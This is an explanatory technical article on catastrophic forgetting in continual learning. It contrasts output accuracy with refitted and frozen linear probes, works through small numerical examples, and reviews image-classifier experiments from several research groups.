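# Representation forgetting and performance forgetting when a neural network is trained on new data

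## Three ways to measure what a network has forgotten

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes those weights gradually until the network's outputs match the desired answers on a set of examples. If training then continues on different examples, accuracy on the first set often collapses, sometimes within a few passes through the new data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is the central difficulty of continual learning, which means training one network on a sequence of tasks or datasets with little or no access to the earlier ones.

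The collapse in accuracy on old classes can have more than one cause. New training may have removed whatever distinguished those classes from one another inside the network. Or the distinction may still be there in a form that the final layer no longer picks up, in which case fitting a new final layer to old examples would restore the accuracy. Experiments can test how often accuracy can be restored this way, and for how long, but they rely on a few measurements that are easy to confuse.

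### Addition facts and the savings test

A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, so adjusting them for a new example also changes its response to old ones. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the harm would be mild, because the effects of many small adjustments on earlier tasks might mostly cancel out, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that the harm could be drastic. Their network learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, and then trained on the 17 that involve a two. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos, and to 1% after five more. By round 15 the network answered none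 of the old sums correctly. The same kind of network learns all the sums when the training mixes them, so the forgetting was not due to a lack of capacity.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt this network and looked for traces of the ones. They used savings, a measure from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. If relearning old material takes less effort than learning comparable new material, some of the old material survived. They trained the network on the ones for 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass through a set of examples), then on the twos for 40 epochs, and then on the ones and threes together. Over the first 25 epochs of this last phase, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network trained from scratch on the ones and threes learned both equally well, so the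 difference was not due to the ones being easier.

In that experiment, accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three epochs of retraining and to 97.5% after five. This is weaker evidence of savings than it looks, because over the same five epochs the network did about as well on the threes, which it had never seen before, so the case for savings depends on the longer comparison.

Hinton and Plaut had reported a related effect two years earlier in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). Their network learned 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary strings, then five new pairings that disturbed the old ones. When they retrained it on only some of the original 100, early on the pairings they left out improved almost as much as the ones they rehearsed, even when they rehearsed only a tenth of the set. Each connection had a fast-decaying weight as well as the ordinary one,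 but the analysis holds without it.

Rehearsing some of the old pairings also improves the others because each pairing is spread over many weights, and rehearsal pushes all the weights back towards their former values. In a simplified network with a single linear output and random strings of zeros and ones, a small step of retraining on one pairing improves any other pairing by an expected quarter of what direct retraining would give it. If 50 of 100 pairings are rehearsed, each unrehearsed pairing gets a quarter of the direct improvement from each of the 50. Each rehearsed pairing gets the full improvement from its own retraining and a quarter from each of the other 49. The unrehearsed pairings therefore improve by (50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25), or about 0.94, times as much as the rehearsed ones. Hinton and Plaut compared old pairings with other old pairings. Hetherington and Seidenberg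 later compared old items with new ones, as measuring savings in Ebbinghaus's sense requires.

Both experiments showed that a network can fail completely on old material and still retain some information about it. French cautions that, according to later work, not all catastrophic forgetting is this shallow. Savings also don't show where the surviving information was, because relearning changes every weight in the network. Newer work mostly leaves the network unchanged and trains a small classifier on its internal representations.

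### Backbone, readout and linear probe

A network can be divided into a backbone and a readout. The backbone turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called activations. The readout, or head, is the final layer, which turns the activations into an answer. For each possible class, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. The class with the highest total is the network's answer. In a language model, the possible answers are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary, and the readout consists of the output embeddings, one list of weights for each word or fragment.

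A linear probe is a simple classifier, like the readout, that a researcher trains on a network's activations while holding the network fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a tool for studying a network's intermediate layers. They observed that classes became easier to separate linearly from each layer to the next. Because a probe can do little more than draw a flat boundary, its success means that the backbone has already mostly separated the classes. A more powerful classifier might succeed by separating them itself.

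### When the network knows which task it faces

How much a network appears to have forgotten depends heavily on the test. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of a network that first learns to tell cats from dogs and later learns to tell cows from horses. In task-incremental testing, the tester tells the network that a picture belongs to the cat-and-dog task, and only the scores for cat and dog count. In class-incremental testing, the network must choose among all the classes it has seen. If it scores a picture of a cat at 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 9 for cow, it passes the task-incremental test but fails the class-incremental test, with the same activations.

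Van de Ven and colleagues measured the difference on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which they split into five tasks of two digits each. Networks trained on one pair after another, with no protection against forgetting, averaged 84.32% accuracy under task-incremental testing and 19.89% under class-incremental testing. Guessing would score 50% and 10%. A network that got every image of the last pair right and every earlier image wrong would score 20%, almost exactly the class-incremental result. Choosing among ten digits is only slightly harder in itself, since networks trained on all the digits together reached 99.67% and 98.17%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, networks trained on ten classes at a time scored 61.43% and 7.71%.

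These pairs of figures come from separately trained networks with different readouts, so they measure different things. In the task-incremental networks, each task had its own output units, and training on a new pair of digits sent no error signal to the units for earlier pairs. Accuracy on earlier pairs could therefore fall only because the backbone changed. In the class-incremental networks, all ten output units took part throughout, so every step of training on new digits also pushed down the scores for old ones. Forgetting in these networks combines damage to the backbone with damage to the readout.

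Studies of internal representations therefore usually test within a task. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) give a further reason in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. If the network had to choose among all the classes seen so far, each new task would make the test harder by adding alternatives, and the resulting drop in accuracy would look like forgetting.

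### Output, refitted probe and frozen probe

Suppose a network finishes training on an old task at time a, then trains on something else until time b. At time b, we can measure three different accuracies on the old task.

Accuracy at the output is the share of old test examples that the network's own readout classifies correctly. Performance forgetting is the drop in this accuracy between a and b, and it is what researchers usually mean by "forgetting".

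The accuracy of a refitted probe comes from a new linear classifier, trained at time b on the changed activations with labelled data from the old task. It tests whether the information is still linearly available anywhere in the activations. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used it to define representation forgetting:

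T(W_a f_a(X), Y) − T(W_b f_b(X), Y)

X stands for the old task's test inputs and Y for their correct labels. f_a is the backbone at time a, and f_a(X) is the set of activations it produces for those inputs. f_b(X) is the set the later backbone produces for the same inputs. W_a is the best linear classifier for the earlier activations and W_b the best one for the later activations. The researcher fits each by minimising error on the old task's training data. T is the performance measure, normally accuracy. If W_a scores 90% before the new task and W_b scores 84% after it, representation forgetting is 6 percentage points, regardless of how the accuracy of the network's own output has changed. Representation forgetting can be negative if later training has made the old classes easier to separate.

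The frozen probe applies W_a unchanged to the later network. Its accuracy, T(W_a f_b(X), Y), shows whether the information is still where it was at time a. A readout that receives no training after time a is in effect a frozen probe, so output accuracy in task-incremental tests can collapse even when the activations are only rearranged.

The two probes fit together in a simple sum. The accuracy that a frozen probe loses between a and b equals

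[T(W_a f_a(X), Y) − T(W_b f_b(X), Y)] + [T(W_b f_b(X), Y) − T(W_a f_b(X), Y)]

The first bracket is representation forgetting. The second is misalignment, which is the accuracy that refitting the probe recovers. If a frozen probe's accuracy drops from 90% to 55% and a refitted probe reaches 84%, then 6 points of the drop are due to representation forgetting and 29 to misalignment.

Refitting the probe at time b requires labelled examples of the old task, which someone who has discarded the old data does not have. We also can't tell from a high score where the surviving information came from, because a refitted probe can use features that the network learned from other tasks.

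### A two-dimensional example

The measurements can give different results, as an artificial example with only two activations shows. The activations of one class, "positive", cluster around the point (1, 0) and those of another, "negative", around (−1, 0), with equal numbers of examples and random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. The probe classifies an example as positive when its first coordinate is above zero, and makes almost no errors. The table gives the results after three changes that further training might cause. "Ranking" is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the frozen probe gives the positive example the higher score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

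| Change | New class means | Frozen probe: accuracy | Frozen probe: ranking | Refitted probe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Shift by (−3, 0) | (−2, 0) and (−4, 0) | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| Merging of the two means | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

The frozen probe has the same accuracy in every row, although the three networks are in very different states. After the rotation, the first coordinate contains only noise, and the whole difference between the classes has moved to the second. A refitted probe uses the second coordinate and recovers the original accuracy, so representation forgetting is zero. Davari and colleagues describe the same situation for networks of realistic size. If training only shuffled the activations that enter the readout, forgetting at the output would be total, but the network would lose no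 knowledge about the data.

After the shift, every example lies below zero, so the frozen probe assigns all of them to the negative class, but every positive example still scores higher than every negative one. Moving the threshold from 0 to −3 fully restores the probe's accuracy without changing its direction. Because the classes are equally common here, the new threshold can be found without labels by averaging the examples' scores, which gives −3. Something similar happens in real models. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained small language models on invented biographies and found that further training moved the activations for old facts together in one direction. Subtracting this shared movement eliminated the collapse in recall.

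Only merging is true forgetting, because both classes produce the same cloud of points and no probe of any kind can separate them. In practice, the class means are more likely to move closer together than to coincide. If they end up at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), with the noise unchanged, the best possible classifier is right about 84% of the time, and representation forgetting is about 16 points.

The frozen probe can stay accurate when the representation moves a good deal, as long as the classes lie far apart compared with the noise. After a rotation of 60 degrees it is still almost perfect, at 85 degrees it is right about 81% of the time, and at 180 degrees it is wrong on nearly every example. Its accuracy can therefore hold steady despite large representation drift, which is any change in the activations that the same inputs produce.

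The refitted probe can also miss information because it is linear. Suppose training moves half of the positive examples to (1, 0), the other half to (−1, 0), and all the negative examples to (0, 0). No straight line separates the classes, and the best one is right 75% of the time. All the information is still there, since a classifier with a curved boundary would make practically no errors, but representation forgetting comes out at 25 points.

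### Two meanings of "distribution shift"

All three measurements feed the same old inputs to the network before and after it trains on new data. In continual learning, distribution shift means that the training data change over time. The chapter by van de Ven and colleagues includes this in its definition of the field, with learning to drive in various weather conditions as one example. Further training on snowy roads changes the weights, and so changes the activations for a sunny road as well. Much other machine learning research uses the same term when a finished model receives unfamiliar inputs, such as when a driving system trained only in sunshine encounters snow. That research differs from the three measurements because the inputs change while the weights stay the same.

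A probe can fail because the model was retrained or because the inputs are unfamiliar. Let X be the familiar inputs and X′ the unfamiliar ones. Retraining changes the representations the probe receives from f_a(X) to f_b(X), whereas unfamiliar inputs change them to f_a(X′). Refitting the probe on the original examples may be enough after retraining, but if the inputs have changed, it reproduces the old probe, and only refitting on examples of the new kind can help.

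The model and its inputs often change together. A company that trains a language model further on legal documents will probably use it on such documents, and an older probe is then applied to f_b(X′). Running the original test inputs through both the old and the new model shows how much of the probe's loss comes from the retraining alone.

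## Image classifiers trained on one task after another

The claim that representations forget much less than outputs comes from experiments on image classifiers that three research groups published between 2020 and 2022. Each group trained a network on some classes of image and then on others. They then trained a new classifier on the network's changed activations and tested how well it recognised the old classes. The groups broadly agree that the last layers lose the most, but they disagree about how much, largely because they measured it differently.

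### Retraining from a chosen layer upwards

Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020), in *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, divided three datasets into five two-class tasks each. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). The network had one readout for all ten classes. After training it on the five tasks in turn, they froze every layer up to a chosen one, gave the layers above new random weights, and trained those layers on all ten classes together. If the resulting network matched one trained on all ten classes together from the start, the frozen layers still provided everything the upper layers needed.

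On MNIST, only the output had deteriorated, and retraining just the final layer matched joint training. On CIFAR-10, a shortfall appeared at the second of six points along the network and grew with depth, while on SVHN it began at the fourth. Murata and colleagues suggest that harder tasks cause forgetting in shallower layers. They also found that two methods for limiting forgetting reduced the damage just below the output but not at the output itself.

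This test differs from the refitted linear probe in two ways. When the chosen layer is low, the retrained part is a deep network, which may extract information that no linear probe could. The test also compares the network with a jointly trained one, not with itself at an earlier time. Cats and dogs belonged to different tasks in the CIFAR-10 sequence, so the network never had to tell them apart. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from features it never learned, which would help explain why the damage seemed to start so early.

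### Two halves of CIFAR-10

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) used a simpler design that later researchers copied. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes. In the main version, a network first learned to classify airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own readout, and the test was task-incremental, so guessing would score 20%. The networks typically trained for 30 epochs per task, long enough to fit the training images. The architectures were VGG, a plain stack of layers, and ResNet and DenseNet, which add connections that skip over layers.

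After training on the second task, a linear model was fitted to classify the first task's images from the activations of several layers at once. The table shows accuracy on the first task.

| Classifier | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output, before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network's output, after the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear model on activations, after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
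| Linear model on activations of an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The linear model recovered 93% of the lost accuracy in the ResNet, 96% in the VGG and 83% in the DenseNet. The last row shows untrained networks as a control. A network has many more activations than an image has pixels, and spreading data over so many dimensions can make classes linearly separable even if the network has learned nothing. The untrained networks did far worse, so most of the recovered accuracy depended on training.

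However, much of the recovery may come from lower layers that the second task had hardly changed, so the result does not show that the last layer kept the information. When Ramasesh and colleagues fitted the linear model before the second task, it put most of its weight on the final layers, but when they fitted it afterwards, it relied more on earlier layers. The table also compares the linear model with the network's output before the second task, when the same linear model might have scored higher than that output.

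Other experiments in the paper confirm that the upper layers caused most of the drop in first-task accuracy. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected how well the network learned it. Resetting the top blocks to their weights from before the second task restored much more first-task accuracy than resetting the bottom blocks. The top layers' activations changed most even though their weights had not moved further than those of other layers, possibly because a layer's activations are also affected by changes in every layer below it.

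The information that survived was also useful for relearning. One ResNet was trained on the first task for 90 epochs, on the second for 90, and on the first again for 90. It recovered quickly and ended up more accurate than a ResNet trained on the first task for all 270 epochs.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in the conference version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion about the upper layers. They found the k directions along which a set of activations varies most, with k = 3 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. If the columns of V hold these directions for one set of activations and the columns of U hold them for another, the overlap between the two sets is

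(1/k) ‖VᵀU‖²_F

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 when both sets of directions span the same space and 0 when the spaces are perpendicular. In the upper layers, after the second task, the activations for first-task images overlapped more with those for second-task images than with their own earlier versions. The paper describes this as erasure of the first task's subspace.

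The same version of the paper repeats the linear-recovery results. The two findings are compatible because the overlap covers only the few strongest directions. Old classes can remain separable along weaker directions, or inside the new space, even if the network no longer uses the old space.

### Refitted probes, block by block

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* tested the upper layers directly. Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with the same network designs and training procedure and fitted a separate linear probe to each block before and after the second task. The last column gives Ramasesh and colleagues' earlier measurements of the similarity between old and new activations, where 1 means the two have the same structure.

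| Block | Probe before second task | Probe after | Change in points | Similarity (CKA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 0 | 63.54% | 64.62% | +1.08 | 0.97 |
| ResNet 1 | 68.24% | 69.50% | +1.26 | 0.93 |
| ResNet 2 | 71.62% | 71.34% | −0.28 | 0.88 |
| ResNet 3 | 77.64% | 76.52% | −1.12 | 0.78 |
| ResNet 4 | 80.06% | 78.98% | −1.08 | 0.31 |
| ResNet 5 | 85.82% | 80.10% | −5.72 | 0.22 |
| VGG 0 | 67.94% | 66.86% | −1.08 | 0.95 |
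| VGG 1 | 73.60% | 72.52% | −1.08 | 0.93 |
| VGG 2 | 78.58% | 75.68% | −2.90 | 0.85 |
| VGG 3 | 81.54% | 75.48% | −6.06 | 0.66 |

At the ResNet's output, first-task accuracy fell from about 85% to 63.64%. The first task's readout was in effect a frozen probe. Measured from the 85.82% that the last block's probe reached at first, accuracy fell by about 22 points. The last block lost some information, which accounts for 6 points of representation forgetting, but the other 16 points came from misalignment between the new activations and the old readout.

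The first two ResNet blocks became slightly more useful for the old task. They also had less accuracy to lose, since a probe on the first block never exceeded 65%.

### Longer sequences and larger networks

Davari and colleagues also ran a harder test than a single change of task. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 split into ten successive tasks of ten classes, again with a separate readout for each task. The table tracks accuracy on the first task, where guessing would score 10%.

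| Network | Output after task 1 | Output after task 10 | Refitted probe after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-18, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-101 (deeper) | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |

On the first task, the standard network's output accuracy fell by 61 points. Its refitted probe ended 17 points below the network's original accuracy, which is still a substantial loss. The refitted probes also did better on average across all ten tasks, with 70.8% accuracy compared with 35.5% for the final output.

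A bigger network forgets just as much as a smaller one when forgetting is measured from the network's output. Ramasesh and colleagues had found this in 2020 after varying the number of weights by roughly a factor of ten. But wider networks forget less when forgetting is measured with probes. Widening the network raised the final probe accuracy on the first task by almost 6 points, although it had raised the original accuracy by only 1 point.

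Output accuracy also exaggerates the differences between training methods. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the old readouts' outputs, raised the standard network's final output accuracy on the first task from 20.8% to 36.2%. Replay with 20 stored images per class raised it to 61.3%. The refitted probes scored 64.8% with ordinary training, 70.1% with Learning without Forgetting and 76.0% with replay. Replay therefore beat ordinary training by about 40 points at the output and 11 at the probe.

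A refitted probe can measure features learned from later tasks as well as those retained from the first. In another version of the experiment, the images arrived as a single stream, and the standard network reached only 18.6% on the first task immediately after training on it. By the end of the sequence, its output accuracy had fallen to 12.2%, but a refitted probe scored 39.8%. The network could not have retained that much from its training on the first task, so it must have learned features from later tasks that also suit the first. For the same reason, an absolute drop in probe accuracy can understate how much a network has forgotten.

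### ImageNet and a different training objective

The gap also appears in networks that start from much richer training. Davari and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to 71.59% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then trained it on about 6,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Its ImageNet accuracy fell to 50.89% at the output, while a refitted probe reached 64.49%. When they used indoor scenes as the second task instead, ImageNet accuracy was 53.56% at the output and 66.39% with a refitted probe. Using Learning without Forgetting during training on the indoor scenes raised the output accuracy by almost 12 points and the probe accuracy by less than 2.

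Some of the loss at the output may depend on how training introduces the new readout, which starts with random weights. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Ramasesh and colleagues found less forgetting when they trained only the new readout for the first few epochs. Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem used such a warm-up in the ImageNet experiments that Davari and colleagues repeated without one. After training on indoor scenes, Li and Hoiem's network scored 62.7% on ImageNet, compared with 53.6% in the repetition. After training on birds, the scores were nearly the same (50.7% and 50.9%), so the warm-up may not explain the gap after indoor scenes.

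Representation forgetting also depends on the training objective. Most classifiers learn by cross-entropy, which pushes the readout to give the correct class a high probability. Supervised contrastive training needs no readout and adjusts the backbone so that images of the same class produce similar activations and images of different classes produce dissimilar ones. After the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, refitted probes for the first task scored 70.4% with contrastive training and 64.8% with cross-entropy. In the contrastive network, probe accuracy dropped early in the sequence, then held steady and rose slightly.

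Davari and colleagues used a simple classifier to test what had survived in the final contrastive network. They averaged the network's activations for five images of each old class, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. This gave 48.0% accuracy on the first task, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary network's own readout. Replay with five images per class reached 52.1%, but it had to train on those images throughout the sequence. In a separate sequence that began with ImageNet, a ResNet-18 learned the bird species less well with contrastive training than without it (50.4% compared with 54.5%).

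All these results come from task-incremental tests. Davari and colleagues list this and the similarity of their tasks as limitations, and suggest trying a less similar pair, such as photographs and sketches.

### Why similarity fell to 0.22

In the last ResNet block of the two-task experiment, the similarity score fell to 0.22, although the refitted probe lost less than 6 points. The score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). To compute it, a researcher runs the same images through the earlier and the later network and measures, within each network, how similar the activations are for every pair of images. CKA is high if the pairs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

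The formula, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives it, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

X has a row for each image and a column for each activation in the earlier network, and Y is the same for the later network. The mean of each column is subtracted. Davari and colleagues print the formula with both norms in the denominator squared, and Ramasesh and colleagues do the same in their appendix. This must be a mistake, because with those squares identical activations would generally not score 1.

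CKA stays the same if all the activations rotate together or grow by the same factor. A rotation by 90 degrees can reduce a frozen probe's accuracy to chance and still leave CKA at 1. Stretching some directions more than others changes CKA but not the accuracy of the best linear classifier, which can compensate by adjusting its weights.

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations. The first distinguishes the old classes and has a standard deviation of 3. The second has nothing to do with them and has a standard deviation of 1. Further training shrinks the first to a third of its size and triples the second, so the variances change from 9 and 1 to 1 and 9. Then

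CKA = (9 × 1 + 1 × 9) / (√(9² + 1²) × √(1² + 9²)) = 18/82 ≈ 0.22

The last ResNet block has this same value, but here no information has been lost. The best linear classifier is exactly as accurate as before, because tripling its weight on the first activation undoes the change.

CKA can also stay high when the activations lose all information about the classes. Suppose instead that the classes differ only in the second activation, whose standard deviation is 0.3, while the first again has a standard deviation of 3. If training sets the second activation to zero for every image, the activations no longer distinguish the classes, but CKA stays above 0.999 because the first activation varies much more and dominates it.

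Measurements on real networks show the same mismatch. Probes lost 1.08 points on both the fifth ResNet block, where CKA was 0.31, and the second VGG block, where CKA was 0.93. On the second ResNet block, CKA was also 0.93, but the probe improved by 1.26 points. The comparison is imperfect because the similarity scores come from the networks of Ramasesh and colleagues, while the probe results come from retrained copies.

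Ramasesh and colleagues were therefore right that the upper layers change most. Their freezing and resetting experiments support this without using CKA. But the low similarity scores don't show that those layers lost most of their information. The refitted probe did lose some accuracy, so the change in the last block was not just a stretch or rotation. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports a similar result from a later two-task CIFAR-10 experiment, in which a linear map between new and old activations restored most of the old-task probe accuracy, but usually not all of it.

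### An output accuracy of exactly zero

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, report a larger gap. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, with no protection against forgetting. Output accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to 0.0%. The accuracy of a refitted probe on the last block fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%, so the probe kept 76% of its earlier accuracy.

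The pattern across the layers matches what Davari and colleagues found. Probe accuracy rose from 64.5% to 66.7% in the first block and from 64.0% to 66.3% in the second, and hardly changed in the third (60.5% and 60.3%), so these blocks kept 100 to 104% of their earlier accuracy. The paper also compares the early blocks with the network's original output, and on that basis the first block recovers 122% of the original performance. Most of the excess over 100% was there before any forgetting, because a probe on the first block was already almost 10 points more accurate than the output when the first task ended. The paper has no untrained network as a control, so it is unclear how much of the early blocks' accuracy came from training.

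Trivedi and Melwani then froze the backbone and trained a new readout on the first task, which reached 41.5% accuracy. This is essentially the same test as a linear probe, since both fit a linear classifier to frozen activations, although they regard it as a stronger one. The 5-point difference between the two results probably reflects how well each classifier was fitted. They report that the new readout recovered 75.7% of the original accuracy, based on an original accuracy of 54.8%. Elsewhere they give the original accuracy as 63.0%, which would make the recovery 66%.

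Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of access at the readout. How strongly the zero accuracy supports this depends on how they tested the network, and they don't state whether the tasks shared a readout. By far the most likely arrangement is one readout covering all 100 classes, because the network could then assign every old image to a recently learned class. If the network had to choose only among the first task's ten classes, it would score 10% by always giving the same answer, and to score zero it would have to avoid the correct class on every image. A readout with ten units that every task reused would also score around 10% by chance.

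Other figures fit this explanation. The network scored 75.1% on the last task. If it scored zero on all the others, its average would be 7.5%, close to the 7.71% that van de Ven and colleagues reported for class-incremental learning on the same dataset.

A shared readout affects the backbone during training as well as the scores for the old classes at test time. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which training on the new task pushes features in the backbone away from the readout weights of the old classes.

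In the 2026 experiment, the probe therefore chose among ten classes, while the output almost certainly chose among 100. If the output had been restricted to the first task's ten classes, guessing alone would have narrowed the 47-point gap between them by about 10 points. If it had reached the 20.8% that Davari and colleagues measured with separate readouts, the gap would have shrunk to 26 points.

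The gaps in the two ten-task experiments are almost equal in percentage points, at 44 for Davari and colleagues and 47 for Trivedi and Melwani. But Davari and colleagues' network started from a much higher accuracy. Its gap was 54% of the first task's original output accuracy, compared with 74 to 85% in Trivedi and Melwani's 2026 experiment, depending on which of the two original figures is correct. The networks were also trained differently, so the readout may not account for the whole difference.

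*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) compared the settings more systematically, using several datasets and both pretrained and randomly initialised networks. The gap between output and probe was pronounced when the tasks shared a readout, and significantly smaller when each task had its own.

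## How much of what a task taught survives

A refitted probe can score well on a class that the network never learned. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving out airplanes. The network started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which has no airplane class either. Its output never identified an airplane correctly, but a linear probe trained on all ten classes recognised 45% of the airplanes. The same kind of probe recognised 98% on a network that had learned the airplane class.

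Trivedi and Melwani took a similarly large gap between output and probe as evidence that old knowledge survives. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the airplane result shows that such a gap can arise even when there was nothing to forget.

The probe succeeds because photographs have a lot in common, so features that help a network tell ships from birds also help it recognize airplanes. In 2023, Hess and colleagues used this to raise the main objection to the earlier image experiments. If a probe would do fairly well on a task even if the network had never trained on it, a small drop in the probe's accuracy may mean the network has lost nearly everything the task taught it.

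### Loss relative to gain

Hess and colleagues split MiniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each. A ResNet-18 with random initial weights learned 19 of the tasks one after another, for 50 epochs each, with a separate readout for each task. They held out the twentieth task to test how well the network's features suited something new. They repeated the experiment with five random splits. All tests were task-incremental, so guessing among a task's five classes would score 20%.

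A refitted probe for a task is already well above chance before the network trains on that task, and its accuracy rises as the network learns other tasks, which Hess and colleagues call knowledge accumulation. The network's output stays at chance until then because the task's readout still has random weights. Training on the task brings both to a high accuracy, so the probe's accuracy rises less than the output's and has less room to fall afterwards.

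To allow for this, Hess and colleagues defined relative forgetting as

(r_j,j − r_j+n,j) / (r_j,j − r_j−1,j)

Here r_i,j is the accuracy on task j after the network has trained on task i. The numerator is the accuracy lost over the next n tasks, and the denominator is the accuracy gained while training on task j. A value of 0 means that the network has lost nothing, and 1 means that it has lost everything the task added. The numbers in this example are invented:

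| Measurement | Before the task | Right after it | After later tasks | Gained | Lost | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | 60% | 80% | 62% | 20 points | 18 points | 0.90 |
| Output | 20% | 80% | 22% | 60 points | 58 points | 0.97 |

The output loses about three times as many percentage points as the probe, but both lose almost the same share of what they gained.

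The real networks behaved much like this. Both the output and the probe lost nearly all they had gained on the sixth task, and on later tasks relative forgetting was at least as high for the probe as for the output. The first few tasks were an exception. On the first task especially, the probe's relative forgetting levelled off after one or two further tasks, while the output's kept rising towards 1.

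Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, repeated the test on CIFAR-100. As training continued through the task sequence, the probe's accuracy on the fifth task, averaged over five runs, quickly fell back to its level from before the network had trained on that task. Hess and colleagues found the same general pattern on CIFAR-100, though some of the effects were smaller. They also found it on MiniImageNet, using a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of the linear probe.

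Relative forgetting becomes unreliable when a task adds little, because it is calculated by dividing by the amount the task added. An error of 2 points in the later accuracy changes the result by 0.1 if the task added 20 points, but by 0.5 if it added 4. Hess and colleagues saw this with Barlow Twins, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Each task added little, so relative forgetting fluctuated more, although the overall trend was the same. They suggest that such methods seem to forget less because they learn features that recur from task to task.

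### A network that skips the task

Relative forgetting can still overstate what the network has retained. For the first task, the starting point is the probe's accuracy on an untrained network. The network then learns general features from the next 18 tasks, and these features would raise the probe's accuracy on the first task even if the network had never trained on it. Relative forgetting counts this improvement as retention.

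The exclusion baseline removes the part of probe accuracy on task j that comes from the other tasks. Hess and colleagues trained one network on the full sequence of tasks and a second on the same sequence without task j, then subtracted the second network's probe accuracy on task j from the first's. A positive difference means that the first network has some information about task j that the other tasks did not supply.

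For the first task, the difference was 23.4 percentage points immediately after training and 0.1 points at the end of the sequence. Averaged over the first nine tasks, it fell from 15.4 points to 1.0. The largest final difference was 2.3 points, for the fifth task. All nine final differences were positive, so the networks may have retained a little of what each task taught, but the standard errors were as large as 1.5 points. The second network had also trained on one task fewer, which alone might explain a small difference.

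By the end, a network that had skipped the first task did just as well on it, so the low relative forgetting doesn't mean that the network kept information specific to that task. Hess and colleagues explain that the network can relearn the shared information from later tasks. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the first task teaching features that later tasks kept in use, since both would leave the two networks equally accurate.

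Even general features can be forgotten. In another experiment, Hess and colleagues started from weights trained on the whole of ImageNet, which covers almost the same kinds of image as MiniImageNet. The probes did well at first, but the network quickly lost this advantage as it trained on a series of small, five-class tasks. Hess and colleagues suspect that the lost features did not return because none of these tasks could teach them again.

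### The cost to later learning

Forgetting would matter less if the lost features were useful only for their own task. To test whether they were, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task, ran each image through all the copies, and fitted a probe to the concatenated activations. Because the copies came from an ordinary training run, this ensemble learned exactly what the single network learned, but without forgetting any of it.

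On the task that neither was trained on, the ensemble's probe ended 36.5 points above a probe on an untrained network, and the single network's probe ended 24.9 points above it. The ensemble and the single network are identical after the first task, so the whole difference comes from the other 18. Hess and colleagues report improvements of 27.4% and 9.3% over those 18 tasks. These figures are probably relative to the accuracy after the first task, because they would not fit the totals as percentage points. They fit if that accuracy was about 64%, which makes the improvements roughly 17.5 and 6 points. The ensemble therefore gained almost three times as much from the later tasks as the single network did.

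A longer list of activations also makes classes easier to separate. When Hess and colleagues compressed the ensemble's activations to the original number of dimensions, its accuracy fell slightly but stayed well above the single network's.

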